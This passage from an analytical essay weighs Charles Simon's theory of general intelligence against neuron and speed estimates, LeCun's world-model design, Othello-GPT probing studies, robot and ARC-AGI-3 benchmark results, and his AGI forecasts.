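Even the first row is not a true maximum, because the calculation gives every Thing its own neurons. If Things can share neurons, the limit is far higher. A thousand neurons divided into separate groups of ten can represent only 100 Things, but there are more than 10²³ ways to choose ten neurons from a thousand. Many of those choices would overlap too much to be useful, but a brain could exceed Simon's limit using only a tiny fraction of them.

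As a check, Simon counts what people know. He suggests 30,000 or 40,000 words, perhaps 100,000 things and a thousand faces, and finds it hard to get near a hundred million. This count mostly covers things with names and leaves out much of what a child knows about how blocks wobble and slide. He is right that the resulting graph would fit on a large desktop computer. A terabyte of memory would give each of 160 million Things about 6,000 bytes, enough for a few hundred links. But he also told Adventures in Machine Learning that existing knowledge graphs are about this size. If so, the number of Things is not what keeps machines from general intelligence, and there is little reason to expect general intelligence to appear at one million.

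### Speed and the cerebellum

Computers can store a single value much faster than a synapse can. In *Machine Learning Is Not Like Your Brain Part 6* (KDnuggets, 2022), Simon supposes that each well-timed pair of spikes raises a synapse's weight by 1/256. Setting a weight to one of 256 values could then take 256 pairs, or about a second at a neuron's top rate of 250 spikes a second. A computer writes a byte to the fastest memory on its processor in roughly a nanosecond, about a billion times faster. Writing to main memory takes 50 to 100 nanoseconds, which is still 10 to 20 million times faster than the synapse.

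Simon doesn't believe brains store values this way, however. He thinks a synapse holds a single bit, which a burst of about five spikes can set. That takes 20 milliseconds, a fiftieth of the time. A brain can also change many synapses at once. If one experience changed a million of them in 20 milliseconds, the brain would be making 50 million changes a second, so comparing single values greatly exaggerates the computer's advantage in learning.

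Speed is also a problem for the claim in PRWeb that as few as 160 servers could emulate the neocortex. Version 1.0 processes up to 2.5 billion synapses a second on a desktop computer. Simon says an average neuron fires about once every two seconds, so if most of the brain's hundred trillion connections are in the cortex, about 50 trillion connections there carry a spike each second. Matching that would take about 20,000 such desktops. 160 machines of the same speed would run the emulation more than a hundred times slower than a brain.

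Simon's comparison between Boston Dynamics' robots and the cerebellum, the part of the brain that coordinates movement, has a similar weakness. In Digital Trends he treats the cerebellum's 56 billion neurons as 65 percent of the brain's computing capacity. *Small but Mighty*, a review of myths about the cerebellum, gives more than 50 billion, so his count is about right. But 65 percent is the cerebellum's share of the brain's 86 billion neurons, and neuron count is a poor measure of computing capacity. Most neurons in the cerebellum are tiny granule cells with only about four inputs each, while a typical neuron in the cortex has thousands.

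The robots don't do all of the cerebellum's work either. *Small but Mighty* describes evidence that the cerebellum also contributes to thinking, including that its outer parts expanded in evolution along with regions of the cortex that combine information. Simon admitted on the podcast that he didn't really know what the robots' processors could do. The robots are good evidence that engineers can produce fluid walking with modest hardware, but they provide little evidence of how much hardware the cerebellum's other functions would need.

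### LeCun's alternative

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed a design with many of the same parts in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). One module estimates the state of the world from the senses. A world model predicts the results of possible actions, another module rates those predictions, and the system searches for the actions whose predicted results are rated best. This process is very close to what Simon means by imagination.

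The two designs differ most in where their descriptions of the world come from. Simon's programmers decided that Sallie would store landmarks, turns and outcomes, and wrote code for each. LeCun's system would learn its own descriptions, stored as long lists of numbers, by predicting missing or future parts of what it observes. Because it predicts the description of a scene rather than every pixel, it can ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind. The drawback is that people can't easily read what it has learned, whereas anyone can follow the links from Tripper to three legs.

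Meta tested part of this design in 2025 with V-JEPA 2. Its researchers trained the model on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. Given a picture of the desired result, the model could plan short movements to pick up and place objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. It needed some data about actions, as Simon would expect, but nearly all of its training data was video alone. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to continue this work at his own company, Advanced Machine Intelligence.

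## How AI systems since 2018 bear on the account

While Simon was building Sallie, other developers produced systems that do much of what he said AI could not do, mostly with methods he considered inadequate. How much these systems count against his theory depends partly on how one tests for intelligence, on which Simon has his own view.

### Questions in place of the Turing test

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Simon objects that this measures how human a system seems. He pointed out in INFORMS's *If It Only Had a Brain* (2023) that OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT could pass only if somebody reprogrammed it to lie about its abilities. He also doubts the practical alternatives, such as making coffee or assembling flat-pack furniture, because some intelligent people would fail them for physical or cultural reasons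 and none of them includes the question "what will happen next?", which most children handle well.

Simon would instead ask about space, time, cause and forethought, and judge whether the answers are reasonable. For example, he would ask what would look different from three feet further back. A cup two feet away would then be five feet away and look two-fifths as wide, while a window 30 feet away would look almost the same size. A sensible answer doesn't require working out the fractions, but it does require some idea of where things are. The question therefore tests a machine's internal mental model without asking the machine to pass for a person. The scenes would have to be new, since a system could learn stock answers about perspective from a drawing manual.

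### What Simon has said about language models

A language model is an AI system trained first to predict text, often with images and other data added later. In August 2020, Simon told AI Time Journal that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had remarkable abilities but "no understanding", and that it still wandered off topic. Anyone can observe whether a model wanders, and later models do it much less.

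By February 2023, Simon's main complaint was that ChatGPT's words "exist only in the context of other words", as he wrote in INFORMS. For a person, "soap bubble" is shorthand for how a bubble looks, how briefly it lasts and what happens when it meets another one. Simon thought that to have anything similar, a system would need several senses, a mental model centred on itself, a perception of time, and imagination.

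Simon also made two claims that later events could test. In *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2023), he repeated his argument that no training set could cover every situation a general system might meet, so larger systems would at best appear intelligent. His second claim, in INFORMS, was that it would be "a daunting prospect" to start with a text-based system and add senses, a mental model, and cause and effect, and much more promising to start with a data structure for all of these and add language later. He also argued, in TechTalks' *Why ChatGPT might slow down AGI*, that ChatGPT could delay general intelligence.

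Simon's position has changed little since. In 2025, *Knowledge Graphs For Understanding* still described common sense as what AI lacks. In 2026, Future AI Society's page for Brain Simulator Thought contrasted modelling meaning with "pattern matching alone". Neither text names a task that current models fail.

### An Othello board learned from moves

If symbols that refer only to other symbols can't convey anything about the world, a model trained on symbols alone should not learn to represent what they describe. Kenneth Li and colleagues tested a small case of this prediction in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). They used the board game Othello, in which players place discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move flips the opposing discs it encloses in a line, so one move can change many squares.

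Li's team trained a network called Othello-GPT to predict the next legal move in the board game Othello from the moves so far. Its vocabulary was 60 symbols such as "A4", one for each square a player can choose. The team gave it neither the rules nor a description of the board. They then trained a second, smaller network, called a probe, to work out the contents of each square from Othello-GPT's internal activity. The probe was wrong on fewer than 2 percent of squares, compared with about a quarter when Othello-GPT was untrained. When the researchers altered the activity so that it represented a different board position, the predicted moves changed to suit that position, so Othello-GPT was using the representation to make its predictions.

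In a follow-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a much simpler probe could recover the board if it classified discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. Othello-GPT thus encoded the board from the side of the player about to move, which is at least relevant to Simon's 2023 question of how a system could understand a point of view without ever having had one. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard repeated the test with seven language models and recovered the board layout with up to 99 percent accuracy.

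These results contradict the strong claim that symbols alone can't produce a model of anything spatial. They are weaker evidence that symbols alone can produce a model of a kitchen, because a written description of a kitchen leaves out most of what is in it, whereas a list of Othello moves determines the board exactly.

A model can also represent the board without relying on that representation when the task changes. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) designed a test for this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* In the Othello version, they gave every board position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the network further on a small number of labelled games. Different orders of moves can lead to the same position, so a network that relied on the board should give those games the same label. One score measures how consistently it does this. A second measures how often it gives different positions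 different labels, because a network that always answered 0 would get a perfect score on the first.

The networks had only a weak tendency to rely on the board. They tended to group positions by which moves were legal next, even where the discs differed. This shortcut helps predict legal moves, but it would not help much with a new question, such as who is winning.

Vafa and colleagues found something similar in physics. They trained a network on simulated solar systems, and it predicted orbits accurately even in systems outside its training data. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force falls to a quarter when the planet's distance from its sun doubles. The network's predictions instead fit a nonsensical formula, which changed depending on which solar systems were sampled.

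This weakness matters more to Simon's theory than the probes do, because imagination requires a model that can predict what would happen in hypothetical situations outside its training. A system that can predict a planet's orbit but not the force on it would be poor at predicting what would happen if something pushed the planet. Still, each of these networks learned from one kind of sequence, and large language models learn from far more varied material, so they may not fully share the weakness.

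### Seeing and handling things

In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks included playing a tune on a toy piano and pouring water through a coffee dripper. Each model had five practice runs at each task, then ten scored runs in rooms it had not seen. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored runs, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra made no mistakes on the piano, on an abacus or when fitting parts to a cart on a conveyor. But in 90 attempts by all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

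A three-year-old can push socks into a washing machine but can't add large numbers on an abacus. AI has the opposite abilities, and this contrast is the best current support for Simon's claim that AI lacks skills that small children have.

It is less clear that the models fail because they don't understand laundry. In Anthropic's robot tests, models mostly failed when they had to control the robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller already trained to move the robot. Similarly, a person with numb hands would drop plates even if she knew what a dishwasher was for.

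One case fits Simon's theory more closely. The Chinese news site Wallstreetcn (2026) reported on RoboColiseum, a series of simulated robot tests in which language models beat specialised robot software at following instructions and judging space, but lost to it at tasks such as opening doors and pouring. One model recognised a pot but gripped it awkwardly. When told to hold the handles, it lifted the pot properly with both hands. The model's training text had probably mentioned that people lift pots by their handles, but the model did not apply this to its own grip. In Simon's terms, a link between knowledge and action was missing. However, a one-sentence instruction supplied that link without the model having to learn it through physical trial and error.

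In the same tests, noise in the camera image or a partly covered lens also lowered the scores of all four language models. Simon would expect the senses to be a weak point, but better image processing might fix this problem without giving the models a body.

Models are also improving quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks robot policies, the programs that turn sensor readings into movements, on five benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 17 to 25 percent in the year to August 2026, and then to 43 percent by November. Language models hold the top two places, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. They remain slow, and most tasks on real robots are still unsolved. Even so, these results are strong evidence against Simon's advice about where to start. Developers who added senses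 and actions to text-based systems got further with robots than Simon has reported getting with a shared graph.

### Planning and learning from results

ARC-AGI-3 tests almost directly what Simon means by imagination. A system enters an unfamiliar interactive environment without written instructions and has to explore it, discover the goal, model how the environment works, and plan. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard set-up and 99.9 percent when the software preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. No training set could have covered these environments in the way Simon said a general system would need, so the result is strong evidence against his argument about training examples.

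The gap between the two scores, however, supports another part of his theory. Simon held that a mind must keep its working picture of a situation up to date, and a system that loses this picture after every step has to rebuild it. In one RoboColiseum test, GPT-6 Astra had to put blocks in a box. It succeeded in all four layouts with a record of its earlier actions, but in only two without one. In the two failures, it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same unsuccessful movement. Four layouts is a very small sample, but Simon would predict this sort of mistake in a system that can't store an action together with its result.

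Models keep only limited information from experience. In the humanoid tests, the only things a model carried from practice into the scored runs were the notes and code it had written. A useful note might record that a plate slipped when the robot held it by the rim, which is very close to Simon's triple of situation, action and outcome. Feedback can also help within a single project. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee had GPT-6 Astra paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm, with impressive results after five iterations.

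But five practice runs and a set of notes did not teach any model to load a washing machine. Each scored run also began from the same copy of the notes, so the test could not show whether skill builds up over months, as a child's does. *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* (August 2025) suggested memory and continuous learning as functions that AI might lack, but its author did not know what was missing, since ChatGPT already had a form of memory. Of all Simon's components, current systems look least like a child in this kind of learning. Written notes are clearly a partial substitute for it, and whether they can become a full one is still open.

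### What "no understanding" would have to predict

No large model shows clearly what a system can learn from text alone, because developers also train these models on images, people's ratings of their answers and the results of their own actions in software. Simon could say that the models improved because they acquired some of the senses and experience he had asked for. He accepts simulated environments, so he could even count a model that learns by running programs as embodied, but then his embodiment requirement would no longer distinguish his approach from the one he criticises.

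Simon could also reply that good performance is not understanding. But this is hard to reconcile with a definition of AGI based on performance and a test that judges answers. Unless he also predicts that systems without physical experience will get something wrong, the reply is only a definition of understanding.

One such prediction would be that these systems fail more often on new physical situations than on equally difficult questions about other subjects, such as contracts. More text should narrow the gap only a little, while practice handling objects, even simulated ones, should narrow it a lot. The benefit should also appear in written answers, such as which way a tray tips when somebody takes a cup from one side. If extra text worked just as well, Simon would be wrong about the need for a body. If he expected no difference in any answer or action, "understanding" would have no bearing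 on whether a machine can do what people do.

The unwashed laundry fits the first part of this prediction. It doesn't test the rest, because Artificial Analysis did not compare models that differed only in physical experience.

### Simon's forecasts

The book's boldest forecasts come from Kirkus Reviews, and others from Digital Trends and the August 2020 interview with AI Time Journal.

| Forecast | Made in | Due |
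|---|---|---|
| Computers exceed human intelligence in 5 to 20 years | 2018 | 2023 to 2038 |
| The pieces of AGI come together in as little as ten years | 2018 | 2028 at the earliest |
| Machines are a million times as smart as people in 30 years | 2018 | 2048 |
| AGI succeeds within the decade | 2020 | By 2030 |
| Most people agree that AGI exists, perhaps 10 or 20 years after that | 2020 | Possibly as late as 2050 |

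The third forecast cannot be checked without a unit of smartness, but the others have held up well so far. The best models of late 2026 arguably already qualify as AGI under Simon's 2019 definition, which requires a system to match an average person at most thinking tasks. The case for calling them AGI is weaker under his 2021 definition, which requires the ability to learn any intellectual task a human can.

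Simon was also right that people would argue about whether AGI had arrived. In September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "I do think we're there." As AGI Society notes, neither offered a definition or a test, and both have products to sell. Simon predicted in 2023 that the argument would last perhaps a decade after credible experts began to say that AGI had arrived. If Huang and Brockman count as credible experts, the argument should end around 2036, well before the latest date implied by his 2020 forecast.

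Simon also expected progress to be uneven, with AI superhuman in some areas and less able than a three-year-old in others. How AI compares with a child then depends heavily on the task. In the 2020 interview, for example, he said that his Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, seemed smarter than a three-year-old, but also that most of AI's shortcomings were in things any three-year-old can do.

Simon's reasons for expecting AGI soon have held up less well than his dates. In 2023 he guessed that 1 to 10 percent of human DNA might define the neocortex, so AGI might fit into a program as small as 7.5 megabytes. He thought a research team could write that program in a few years once it knew what to write, and he wanted researchers to look for it instead of enlarging their datasets. Most kept enlarging them, and the systems that Huang and Brockman call AGI descend from GPT-3.
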